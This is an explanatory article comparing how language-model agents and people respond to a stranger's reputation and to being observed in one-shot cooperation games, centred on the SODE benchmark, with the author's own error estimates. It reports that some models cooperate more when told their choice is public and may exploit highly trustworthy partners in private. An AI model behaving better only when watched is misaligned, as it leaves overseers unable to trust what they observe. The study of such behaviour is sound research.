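# Testing whether AI agents respond to reputation as people do in one-shot cooperation games

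## Reputation, observation and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

People tend to help strangers who have a record of helping others, and to behave better when others can see them. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents built on language models (systems that produce text in response to text) do the same. They use a method from experimental economics, in which they describe a simple game to the model, add some information about the other player, and record whether the model cooperates.

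*SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), a set of tests for language models by Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), gives a typical trial. The model reads a description of a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which it and a stranger each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without knowing the other's choice. The description includes the points that each combination earns. The model also sees the stranger's recent choices, C C C D C, and public score of +3, which counts +1 for each C and −1 for each D. In the public version, the model is told that its own choice will go on record, where future opponents can see it, and that its reputation will rise by a point for C or fall by a point for D. In the private version, it is told that its choice is anonymous and leaves no record. The model then writes a short justification and one letter, C or D.

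### Why defection pays

The points in the trial are as follows, with the model's points first and the stranger's second.

| | Stranger plays C | Stranger plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Model plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the stranger cooperates, the model gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the stranger defects, the model gets 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The stranger faces the same payoffs, so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

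Any four payoffs create the same problem if T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the sucker's payoff (0). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners.

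Defecting is the dominant choice because it earns more points whatever the stranger does. Let p be the probability that the stranger cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. The difference is p + 1, which is positive for every p and grows with p, from 1 point against a certain defector to 2 points against a certain cooperator. A player who wants only points from this one round should therefore defect against everybody. If a good score is a sign that the stranger will cooperate, the player gains slightly more by defecting against a stranger who has one. So if a model cooperates more as the score rises, the payoffs of the round cannot be the reason.

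Models can do this calculation. Jung and colleagues quote a passage in which Qwen3-8B compares 3p with 4p + 1 and picks D. The model was playing 30 rounds against the same opponent, and the comparison left out how that opponent would react. In a single round, the opponent has no chance to react.

### The helping game

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built their theory of reputation on a simpler game, the helping game, which other writers call the donation game or donor game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. The recipient makes no move, and if the donor refuses, neither player pays or gains anything. A donor who will play only once and cares only about their own payoff therefore refuses.

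When two players each decide whether to help the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets b − c if both help, b if only the other player helps, −c if only they help, and 0 if neither helps. With b = 3 and c = 1, these payoffs are 2, 3, −1 and 0. Helping always lowers a player's own payoff by c, whatever the other player does. The game in the SODE trial does not quite fit this form, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector (see the table above), so no single value of c works.

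Another difference matters more for interpreting the tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stranger's record is also evidence about what the stranger is about to do, whereas the recipient in a helping game has no decision to predict.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Two people who expect to meet again have a reason to help each other that the payoff table leaves out, since each can later repay help or punish a refusal. This is called direct reciprocity, and it can sustain helping only when w, the chance that the same two players meet again, exceeds c/b. Flood and Dresher's players did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds, but the mathematician John Nash pointed out early on that, because the game was repeated, this was no evidence against defecting in a game played once.

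In indirect reciprocity, the return for helping someone comes from a third party. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it in two steps: A observes that B helps C, and A then helps B. No two players need to meet twice, but the group needs information about who did what. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* says that indirect reciprocity relies on the group's collective memory, whereas direct reciprocity relies on each individual's memory of a partner.

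### Image scoring

The public score in the SODE trial is a version of what Nowak and Sigmund call an image score. Everyone starts at 0. A donor gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, whoever the recipient is, and the recipient's score stays the same. Each player has a threshold k as their strategy and helps only those whose score is at least k. Players with a very low k help everyone, and those with a very high k help no one. Players with k = 0 help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

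Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of 100 such players with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each player had about 2.5 turns per generation, as donor or recipient, and left offspring in proportion to its payoff. The chance of meeting the same partner again was negligible. After 166 generations every surviving player had k = 0, so helping had prevailed without direct reciprocity.

They also worked out when this can happen, using a reduced model in which a player's score is good or bad depending only on his or her last choice as donor. The population contains defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who help anyone except a recipient they know to have a bad score. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Helping can be stable only if

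q × b > c.

In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so over a long game the player can expect on average one turn as recipient before the next turn as donor resets the score. In a population of discriminators, a recipient with a bad score loses the benefit b only if the donor knows the score, which happens with probability q. A good score is therefore worth qb, and earning it means giving up c. Helping leaves the player better off if qb is greater than c, so with c = 1 and b = 3, donors must know the recipient's score more than a third of the time.

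This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The game must also go on long enough for the good score to yield a net benefit, with an average number of rounds above (bq + c)/(bq − c). For c = 1 and b = 3, that means more than 2 rounds if everybody knows every score, and more than 5 if donors know half of them. If the game ends after one round, defectors always win. The population must also start with enough discriminators.

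Image scoring is also a crude record of behaviour. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses a point, just as they would for refusing a generous player. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, analyse more refined rules, several of which let a player in good standing refuse a bad recipient without penalty. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain another weakness when they outline the theory in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Once the defectors are gone, players who help everyone do just as well as discriminators. If these unconditional helpers become common, nobody is left to refuse defectors, who can then return.

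The SODE trial uses the cruder rule. The single D in C C C D C might have been a selfish choice or a refusal to cooperate with a known defector. The score drops by a point either way, and a model (or a person) couldn't tell from the trial which it was.

### What a single round removes

Jung and colleagues use single-round trials to rule out direct reciprocity. This works because the stranger has no later move with which to repay or punish the model.

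A one-shot game is played only once with a given partner, so the model may still have future interactions with others to consider. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language-model agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. No agent ever faces a previous partner, but donors receive information about what the recipient did earlier, so an agent can still benefit from a good reputation.

The public notice in the SODE trial describes a similar situation, since future opponents will see the model's choice. By cooperating, the model gives up 1 or 2 points now. If a better record later leads a single opponent to play C instead of D, the model gains 3 points if it cooperates in that later round, or 4 if it defects. If the model treats the notice as true and predicts that later opponents will reward a good score, maximizing its own points may be reason enough to cooperate under the public notice,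 but gives it no reason to cooperate under the private one. Jung and colleagues generated their trials in advance, so there are no later opponents, but the model has no information that would show this.

### Responding to a record and responding to an audience

The trial varies the stranger's record and whether the model's own choice is public or private. Jung and colleagues measure the two effects separately. The reputation gradient measures whether the agent treats strangers differently according to how they have treated others. It is the cooperation rate towards opponents with high scores minus the rate towards opponents with low scores. The observability effect measures whether the agent acts differently when its choice will become known. It is the cooperation rate when the choice is public minus the rate when it is private.

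Imagine two agents that follow fixed rules. Each plays equally many trials of four kinds.

| Rule | High score, public | High score, private | Low score, public | Low score, private | Reputation gradient | Observability effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if the stranger's score is high | C | C | D | D | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate if the choice is public | C | D | C | D | 0 | 1 |

An agent following the top rule discriminates perfectly between partners by reputation and ignores whether it is observed, while an agent following the bottom rule responds only to being observed and treats a habitual defector like anyone else. Both cooperate in exactly half of their trials, so the overall cooperation rate alone can't distinguish them.

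When reputations are simply good or bad, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists four rules for responding to them: cooperate with everyone, with no one, only with the good, or only with the bad. Cooperating with everyone and cooperating with no one both give a reputation gradient of zero, so the overall cooperation rate is still worth reporting to distinguish them.

The two responses are less independent within a whole population. Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who looked only at their own score when deciding whether to help, and fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative. When players considered both their own score and the recipient's, 55% to 80% were cooperative, depending on the version. This is because a good score brings no benefit if no one acts on other players' scores. An individual agent can still have either response without the other, and evidence for one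 is not evidence for the other.

### The models, and what their choices can reveal

Anything that might lead a language model to cooperate or defect has to come from its prompt, the text that the researcher gives it, or from what it learned in training. No real person receives the other player's points, and the model can't exchange its own for anything.

The tests compare instruction-tuned models with reasoning models. Instruction-tuned models have been trained to follow requests, and they answer more or less at once. Reasoning models have had further training to write out extended reasoning before they answer. The SODE prompts ask both kinds for a letter and a justification of under 100 words, but the reasoning models first write up to 60 lines of thinking in a separate block. Jung and colleagues tested two small instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-3-12b-it) and three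 small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think).

With either kind, the test measures choices, and motives must be inferred. Jung and colleagues define "image concern" as the cooperation rate in public trials minus the rate in private trials. A model could produce a positive difference because it cared how it appeared to others, or only because it expected later opponents to reciprocate. The model's written reasoning may help to tell these motives apart, but it is also a response to the prompt and may not accurately describe what led to the choice.

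## How people respond to a stranger's record and to being observed

Comparing how language models and people respond to reputation requires human results measured in the same way. Economists and biologists have run many experiments on the reputation gradient and the observability effect. Most used the helping game and paid students according to the points they earned. People show both effects, but their sizes vary with the experiment's design. Very few of these experiments gave each participant only one decision.

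### Helping people who have helped others

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first experimental test of indirect reciprocity. Seventy-nine Swiss students played in eight groups, and a donor could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. Each student played under a pseudonym, six times as donor and six times as recipient, and the experimenters told them that direct reciprocity was impossible. Before choosing, the donor saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions as a donor. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

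This comparison uses each score's deviation from the average for the group and round, because a raw score of +3 is unremarkable late in the game in a generous group but outstanding early in a stingy one.

Wedekind and Milinski did not report the average scores, but a replication with 60 participants in London, *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), did. Recipients whom players helped had scores averaging 0.92 points above the mean for their group and round, and those whom they refused averaged 0.46 points below it (p = 0.015). This comparison excludes 11 players who treated everyone alike by always or never giving. When the replicators analysed each choice separately, the effect was significant only with scores adjusted for group and round, and only with those players and the first round excluded. They also failed to reproduce the original study's secondary finding that people who rarely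 gave were choosier about whom they gave to.

This is fairly weak support on its own, but *Cooperation through Image Scoring* also lists nine earlier experiments with much the same design, all of which found that donors favour recipients with good records. Five shared authors with the original study and four came from other groups. The direction of the effect is therefore not in much doubt, but its size is unclear, because comparing the scores of helped and refused recipients doesn't show how much the helping rate rises with the score.

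### Refusals that the recipient deserved

Under image scoring, a donor loses a point even for refusing to help a habitual defector. Under an alternative rule called standing, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so refusing someone who has lost it does not harm the donor's standing.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a 2001 experiment in which Milinski and colleagues tested which of the two rules people follow. Each of the 23 groups had six participants and a seventh player who was secretly instructed never to help. The others eventually refused to help this player in return. If people judge by standing, they should keep helping those who refused this player, but if they judge by image score, they should help them less.

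Over 16 rounds, players who had refused to help the habitual refuser were refused help almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They seem to have expected this, since they compensated by refusing other people less often. In 12 of the groups, the experimenters also told players about the people the recipient had helped or refused, which made no obvious difference. Perhaps the players learned little from this, because they had all watched every earlier interaction. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), who also varied how much of the record donors could see, got similar results.

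The review suggests that people mark strangers down for justified refusals because it is hard to tell which refusals were justified. A donor has to know the standing of the person refused, which depends on whether that person's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on. One missing record can make this impossible to determine, whereas a running total is still roughly right when a few entries are missing. This explanation was offered after the fact, but whatever the reason, a model that marks a stranger down for a justified refusal is doing what these participants did, even though it is a mistake under the theory.

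### Separating reciprocity from reputation building

The donors in all of these experiments had scores of their own, so when A helps B, who has a good record, A may be rewarding B or may just be raising A's own score. Seinen and Schram (2006) ran a helping game in which donors saw the recipient's last six decisions. Many donors relied on the recipient's score, but a substantial share of them also considered their own, and the design could not show how much of the helping was due to each.

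Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, solved this by giving only half of the players a public score at any time. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions of 16. In each of 80 periods, the software paired them at random and made one member of each pair the donor, who could pay 6 points to give the recipient 15. Ten points were worth 1 Swiss franc, and the average student left with about 29 francs. A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Each player's score was public for half of the experiment and private for the other half, and all players knew this from the start.

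Donors knew whether their own score was public, and so whether later donors would see their choice. Those with a private score could still see the recipient's score if it was public. If these donors help high scorers more often than low scorers, they can't be doing it to influence their own score. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity.

The table shows how often donors helped, counting only recipients who had already made five decisions.

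| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score private** | 37% | 32% |

The observability effect is the difference between the rows, 37 percentage points in both columns. It had the same sign in all five sessions. Players in the same session influence each other, so Engelmann and Fischbacher treated each session, rather than each of the 80 players, as one independent observation. If public scores made no difference, the chance of all five sessions showing an effect in that direction would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

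The columns compare recipients whose record the donor could see with recipients whose record was hidden. They differ by only 5 points because the effects of good and bad records largely cancel out among the visible ones, so this difference does not measure the reputation gradient.

### How steeply helping rises with the score

To measure the gradient, Engelmann and Fischbacher fitted a probit model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

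Pr(help) = Φ(−2.185 + 0.470r + 1.732D − 0.164rD)

Here r is the number of times the recipient helped in their last five turns, and D is 1 if the donor's own score is public and 0 if it is private. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number into a probability. The last term lets the effect of the recipient's record depend on whether the donor's score is public. Substituting the values of r gives the first two columns of rates below.

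| Times recipient helped, out of 5 | Donor's score private (model) | Donor's score public (model) | All donors (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| 2 | 11% | 56% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 68% | 43% |
| 4 | 38% | 78% | 64% |
| 5 | 57% | 86% | 66% |

The observed rates follow from the profits that Engelmann and Fischbacher report for each score. A player is the donor half the time and the recipient the other half. A player who keeps a score of r therefore gives up 0.6r points per period (6 × r/5 × ½) and receives 7.5h points (15 × h × ½), where h is the chance of getting help. Players with a score of 4 earned a net 2.42 points per period on average, so h must have been 64%.

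The size of the human reputation gradient depends on which scores count as high and which as low. Between recipients who had helped five times and those who had helped once, the modelled gradient is just over 50 points for donors with private scores and just over 40 for donors with public ones. Between recipients who had helped four times and those who had helped twice, it is 27 and 22 points, respectively.

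The experiment also has few observations at the bottom of the scale. Only about one in eight public scores was 2 or lower, and 12 of the 13 meetings with a recipient who had helped in none of their last five turns involved the same person. Nobody helped in those meetings. A test that shows a model as many habitual defectors as habitual cooperators therefore includes low scores that people in this experiment rarely saw.

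Having a public score made donors less selective. An earlier working paper, Engelmann and Fischbacher's *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game* (2004), gives the estimated rise in the helping rate from a recipient who never helped to one who always did. Across sessions, this rise ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 for donors with private scores and from 0.30 to 0.62 for donors with public scores, and it was larger for donors with private scores in every session. This makes sense, because a donor who needs a good score will sometimes help a low scorer just to get it. However, the difference can no longer be distinguished from noise when the analysis includes recipients who had made fewer than five decisions.

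### What share each motive had

Donors helped recipients with public scores 74% of the time when the donors' own scores were public and 37% of the time when they were private. Removing the incentive to build a reputation therefore roughly halved the rate of helping. Not all of the remaining help was a response to the recipient's record, because donors still helped 32% of the time when both scores were private. This suggests that some people help regardless of reputation, out of altruism or because the recipient gains more than the donor loses.

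The averages hide large differences between people. Everyone played with both a public and a private score, so Engelmann and Fischbacher could compare how each player behaved under the two. Generally, 80% helped more when their score was public. Forty-three of the 80 players at least doubled their helping rate, including 20 who never helped with a private score but did so several times with a public one. The researchers classified 39 of the 80 as reciprocal, meaning that their helping clearly rose with the recipient's score. Eight of the 20 who helped only in public were also selective about whom they helped.

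Players who at least doubled their helping in public and ignored the recipient's record earned 1.23 times their session's average. Reciprocal players, who helped selectively based on that record, earned 0.69 times the average if they responded weakly or not at all to having a public score. Engelmann and Fischbacher take this as a problem for Nowak and Sigmund's account of how indirect reciprocity evolved, since players who look after their own score and ignore everyone else's could take over.

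When comparing models with people, the spread of human behavior matters as much as the average. An agent that cooperates only when observed, or that ignores its opponent's record, behaves like many individual participants even though it differs from the average one.

### Strategy or image

The 37-point effect of a public score could come from strategic reputation building, image concern, or both. Engelmann and Fischbacher attribute it to strategy, and some details of how people played support that explanation.

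The most profitable score was 4 in every session, and 4 was also the most common public score. Going from 4 to 5 cost another 0.6 points per period and raised the chance of getting help only from 64% to 66%, which was worth about 0.1 points. Players whose public score was below 4 became more likely to help, and players whose score was above 4 became less likely to. Someone who mainly wanted to look generous would have had no reason to help less once their score passed 4. Helping also dropped in the last two periods, mainly among the strongly strategic players with public scores, who were still being observed but had little time left to benefit from a good score.

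Donors whose score was private may still have had ulterior motives for helping, because the experimenters could see their choices. Engelmann and Fischbacher cite work by Hoffman and colleagues (1996) in which people gave away less money when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Wanting to look good to the experimenter might explain why people helped at all, but donors still chose whom to help by the recipients' records when no later donor would know what they had done.

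Direct reciprocity could also have affected donors' decisions. With 16 players, each of a recipient's last five decisions had a 1 in 15 chance of involving the current donor, so the chance that at least one did was about 29%. A high score was thus slight evidence that the recipient had once helped this donor. Donors might also have helped hoping to encourage the recipient to help others later, but that motive should have weakened as the end approached, and donors with private scores hardly changed their behaviour.

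Donors with nothing to gain still cared about the score. If they had simply wanted to help, or to increase everyone's total earnings, they would have helped all recipients equally. If they had disliked inequality, they would have given more help to poorer recipients, but up to a score of 4, players with higher scores were richer and got more help. Engelmann and Fischbacher find that a model by Levine (1998) fits best, in which people care more about those they believe care about others, and a good score is evidence of that. The model also explains why donors treated recipients with hidden scores much like those with average scores.

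### Being observed in a group

Other researchers have studied observation in public goods games. Each member of a group can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. If four people can each put in 1 euro and the pot doubles, every euro returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it. Each person therefore does best by paying nothing, although all four would double their money if everyone paid in.

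*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* also describes an experiment by Semmann and colleagues, who gave each player two pseudonyms. Players used one in both a public goods game and a helping game, so their contributions could affect how much help they got later. They used the other only in the public goods game. Twenty groups of six played under both names, half of them in each order, and contributed much more under the name that carried over. Players made their choices in front of the same group under both names, and only the chance to benefit from their reputation in the helping game differed, so this result also suggests that they were acting strategically. In a related experiment, contributions held up while rounds of the two games alternated, but collapsed once the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow.

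Scores seem to do little without such a second game. In *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) tested several scoring rules within group games and found that cooperation declined steadily under all of them. In a group game, a player can't withhold a contribution from one low scorer without withholding it from everyone else. The strong effects of public scores come from two-person games and won't necessarily appear wherever reputations are visible.

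In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared identifiable with anonymous players in something closer to a video game. Five players collect apples in an orchard, and the apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Anyone can clean the river, but they can't pick apples while doing so. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and participants saw only their own bar. The 120 participants, mostly students at University College London, played seven episodes of about two minutes under each condition. Half of the groups played the identifiable condition first.

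Groups cleaned for an average of 396 steps when identifiable and 337 when anonymous, a difference of about 18%. They also earned a quarter more when identifiable, 1,227 points compared with 982. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been concerned with what others thought about how much they cleaned. The average rating was 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. Few human studies check in this way whether the manipulation affected what participants were thinking about. The ratings show that people felt observed, but not whether they worried about their image itself or about what the others might do next.

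They also can't show that the worry caused the extra cleaning. Participants could see from the coloured avatars and the bars what everybody else was doing, which helped the groups take turns at the river. Turn-taking was more common in the identifiable condition, and groups that did more of it earned more. The bars would also have let people clean only as long as others did their share, which is conditional cooperation. Participants could also fine each other, and it is easier to fine a free rider they can recognize. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that reputation need not be the mechanism.

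They did show that a concern for image could produce such a pattern. They trained artificial agents by trial and error, with points for apples and an additional term

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the agent's own recent contribution and c̄ is the group average. Since α was about 2.7 and β about 0.2, an agent lost far more by cleaning less than the others than by cleaning more. This is image concern in mathematical form, because the penalty applies whether or not anyone responds. Groups of these agents cleaned for 422 steps when identifiable and 299 when anonymous. But an agent with a built-in aversion to falling behind can hardly reveal whether people have one.

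### Being observed with nothing to gain

The Hoffman and colleagues result mentioned above is closer to a test of image concern. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the giver has no future partner to impress. People gave less when even the experimenter could not identify them, which suggests that some of the giving was meant to look good to the experimenter. Andreoni and Petrie (2004) found that when people could contribute to a public good either anonymously or with an announcement, they overwhelmingly chose the announcement.

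A picture of eyes is a far weaker cue. Haley and Fessler (2005) introduced the idea that such a picture is enough to make people more generous, which became known as the watching-eyes effect. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, failed to support it (e.g. Northover et al., 2017). The evidence for an effect of real observers is stronger. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson among the work that links cooperation to being identifiable. So a model that ignored a passing hint of an audience, but responded to a plain statement that others would see its choice, would fit the human pattern.

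### Human benchmarks

Most of these participants made many decisions for real money. Students had six turns as donor in Wedekind and Milinski's experiment and about 40 in Engelmann and Fischbacher's, while participants in Hughes and colleagues' study played 14 episodes. Even where people never knowingly met the same partner twice, they could learn how their group treated good and bad records and adjust their choices. A language model that gets one description and gives one answer can't do this, so its choice is most comparable to a participant's first decision. The published averages either leave out that decision or combine it with all the later ones.

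The game also differs, since nearly all the figures on strangers' records come from the helping game. In a prisoner's dilemma, people may also cooperate with a high scorer because they expect cooperation in return, so the effect of a partner's record on people's cooperation could well be larger there. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of each effect than to the size a model should reproduce.

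| Effect | Sign | Approximate size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's record, donor's own score private | Positive | Helping rises from 4% to 57% between recipients who helped once and five times out of five (fitted) | Paid helping game, 80 periods; Engelmann and Fischbacher |
| Recipient's record, donor's own score public | Positive | Helping rises from 44% to 86% over the same range (fitted) | Same experiment |
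| Excusing a justified refusal | Little or none | Refusers penalized almost as often as image scoring predicts | Helping game, 16 rounds; *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* |
| Donor's own score public instead of private | Positive | 37 percentage points | Paid helping game, later donors can reward a good score; Engelmann and Fischbacher |
| Identifiable instead of anonymous | Positive | 18% more cleaning | Paid group game, 14 episodes, players also see each other's contributions; Hughes and colleagues |
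| Public scores within a group game | No lasting benefit | Cooperation declined under every scoring rule | Repeated group game with no separate helping game; Duca and Nax |
| Picture of eyes | Not established | Later meta-analyses failed to support an effect | No real observer |

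## The SODE test: design, results and margins of error

SODE, which Jung and colleagues at Korea University published in May 2026, has three parts. In one, a model plays 30 rounds against the same opponent, and in another it plays in a group. The third consists of reputation trials, in which the model makes a single decision per trial, unlike participants in most of the human experiments.

### Five small models

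Jung and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, is a rough measure of its size.

| Class | Model | Maker | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 8 billion |
| Instruction-tuned | gemma-3-12b-it | Google | 12 billion |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion |
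| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek | 7 billion |
| Reasoning | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion |

All five models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word. A model can therefore answer C to a prompt on one trial and D on the next, so estimating its cooperation rate takes many trials.

### The trial set

The researchers generated a fixed set of 1,010 trials in advance. In 1,000 of these, the test trials, the stranger has a public score between −5 and +5 and a recent history that adds up to that score. Each of the 11 possible scores appears in about 91 trials, split evenly, to within one trial, between the public and private notices. This keeps a response to the score from being mistaken for a response to the notice, or the reverse.

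The other 10 are control trials, which show no score or history and use the private notice. They measure how often a model cooperates with somebody it knows nothing about. There are no public control trials, so the test can't show whether the notice matters when the stranger has no record.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose Qwen3-8B gets a private trial with a stranger who has mostly defected. The prompt first describes the game and its payoffs. The simplified template that Jung and colleagues published gives only the model's own points for each combination of choices. The prompt then gives the stranger's public score, −3, and recent history, D D C D D.

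The notice follows, and in a private trial it reads "Your action is anonymous and will not be recorded." The public notice begins "Your action will be recorded" and ends with the rule for updating the model's reputation. The published template shortens the wording between those two parts.

If Qwen3-8B answers D, the trial counts as one defection against a low scorer and one defection in private. The model's written justification doesn't affect either measure.

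### The two measures

Jung and colleagues sort the scores into three bins: low (−5 to −3), middle (−2 to +2) and high (+3 to +5). If p(C) is the share of trials in which the models chose C, the two measures are

reputation gradient = p(C | high score) − p(C | low score)

observability effect = p(C | public) − p(C | private).

The gradient combines public and private trials, and the observability effect combines all scores. Five of the 11 scores are in the middle bin, so the gradient leaves out nearly half the trials.

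The paper gives these results for each class.

| | Reasoning | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation gradient | 0.532 | 0.372 | 0.160 |
| Observability effect | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| Cooperation rate in control trials | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

Both classes cooperated much more with high scorers than with low scorers. The reasoning models' gradient of 0.532 means they cooperated with at least 53% of high scorers and at most 47% of low scorers, since rates must lie between 0% and 100%. Jung and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, where cooperation generally rises with the score in both classes, more steeply for the reasoning models.

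Observability had much smaller effects. In the chart, the reasoning models cooperated more in public than in private at most scores. The instruction-tuned models did so less consistently, and at some scores they cooperated more in private.

### How precise the effects are

The paper gives no margins of error for the two measures. Estimating them requires the number of trials, which is unclear. An appendix describes the set of 1,000 test trials. If each model answered all of them, there were 3,000 trials for the reasoning models and 2,000 for the instruction-tuned ones. But the caption of the results table mentions 1,000 trials "across models within each family", which could mean 1,000 for each group in total.

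For either count, the usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the corresponding numbers of trials. If the rates are unavailable, setting both to 0.5 is the safe choice. Because p(1 − p) is largest there, the interval is at least as wide as the one the true rates would give.

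The instruction-tuned models' observability effect of 0.039 is smaller than its margin of error, whether there were 1,000 trials for the whole class or 1,000 per model. If there were 1,000 for the class, 500 were public and 500 private, so the standard error is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032 and the margin is 0.062. If there were 1,000 per model, the class had 1,000 public and 1,000 private trials, and the margin is 0.044.

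The table shows the same calculation for the other results. The intervals were calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| | Reported | 95% interval, 1,000 trials per class (arithmetic) | 95% interval, 1,000 trials per model (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, reasoning | 0.532 | 0.448 to 0.616 | 0.484 to 0.580 |
| Gradient, instruction-tuned | 0.372 | 0.288 to 0.456 | 0.313 to 0.431 |
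| Difference in gradient | 0.160 | 0.041 to 0.279 | 0.083 to 0.237 |
| Observability effect, reasoning | 0.116 | 0.054 to 0.178 | 0.080 to 0.152 |
| Observability effect, instruction-tuned | 0.039 | −0.023 to 0.101 | −0.005 to 0.083 |
| Difference in observability effect | 0.077 | −0.011 to 0.165 | 0.020 to 0.134 |

Sampling error can't explain either gradient or the reasoning models' observability effect. It could explain the instruction-tuned models' observability effect, whose interval includes zero under both readings, so these models may have ignored the notice altogether. But the result is close with 1,000 trials per model. If the two models cooperated in fewer than about 27% or more than about 73% of trials, the true margin would be slightly smaller than the effect and the interval would exclude zero.

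The two classes differ in their observability effects on some readings but not on others. With 1,000 trials per class, a difference of 0.077 could be due to chance.

### Ten control trials

The control rates come from far fewer trials, either 10 for each class or 10 for each model. The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few trials. For 2 cooperations in 10 trials, it gives an interval from −5% to 45%, although a negative rate is impossible.

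In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas on simulated evaluations with a known true rate. They generated thousands of datasets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual intervals missed it too often. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly. A Bayesian interval and the Wilson score interval, a 1927 formula that stays between 0 and 100%, worked well at every size.

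Wilson intervals for the control rates come out as follows.

| | Reported rate | 10 trials per class (arithmetic) | 10 trials per model (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60% | 31% to 83% (6 of 10) | 42% to 75% (18 of 30) |
| Instruction-tuned | 20% | 6% to 51% (2 of 10) | 8% to 42% (4 of 20) |

Bowyer and colleagues also mention a related formula for the difference. It gives the 40-point gap a range of −2 to 67 points with 10 trials per class, and 12 to 59 points with 10 trials per model. So the largest contrast in the results table may be due to chance, or it may be real but much smaller or larger than 40 points.

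The published figures give only weak clues about which reading is right. Both control rates are multiples of 10%, as any result from 10 trials must be. If the rates came from 30 and 20 trials, both would be multiples of 10% only about one time in five or six. On the other hand, neither 10 nor 1,000 trials divide evenly among three reasoning models, which suggests that every model answered the full set.

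### The dip at +5

Cooperation generally rose with the stranger's score, but in private trials the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a score of +5 than against one with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that these models tend to exploit very trustworthy partners when their own reputation is not at stake.

Two neighbouring points on a chart are weak evidence for this inference. With 1,000 trials per class, each point is based on about 45 private trials, so a conservative margin for the difference between them is 21 percentage points. With 1,000 trials per model, it is 12 points. The researchers describe the deviation as small and give no figure for it. The chart has four curves, each with ten steps from one score to the next, so a few downward steps would be unsurprising even if cooperation really rose with every increase in score. The two scores also need histories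 of different lengths, since +4 requires an even number of moves and +5 an odd number.

The payoffs give slightly more reason to defect against a trustworthy partner, but that incentive grows along the whole scale, and cooperation rose with the score nearly everywhere else.

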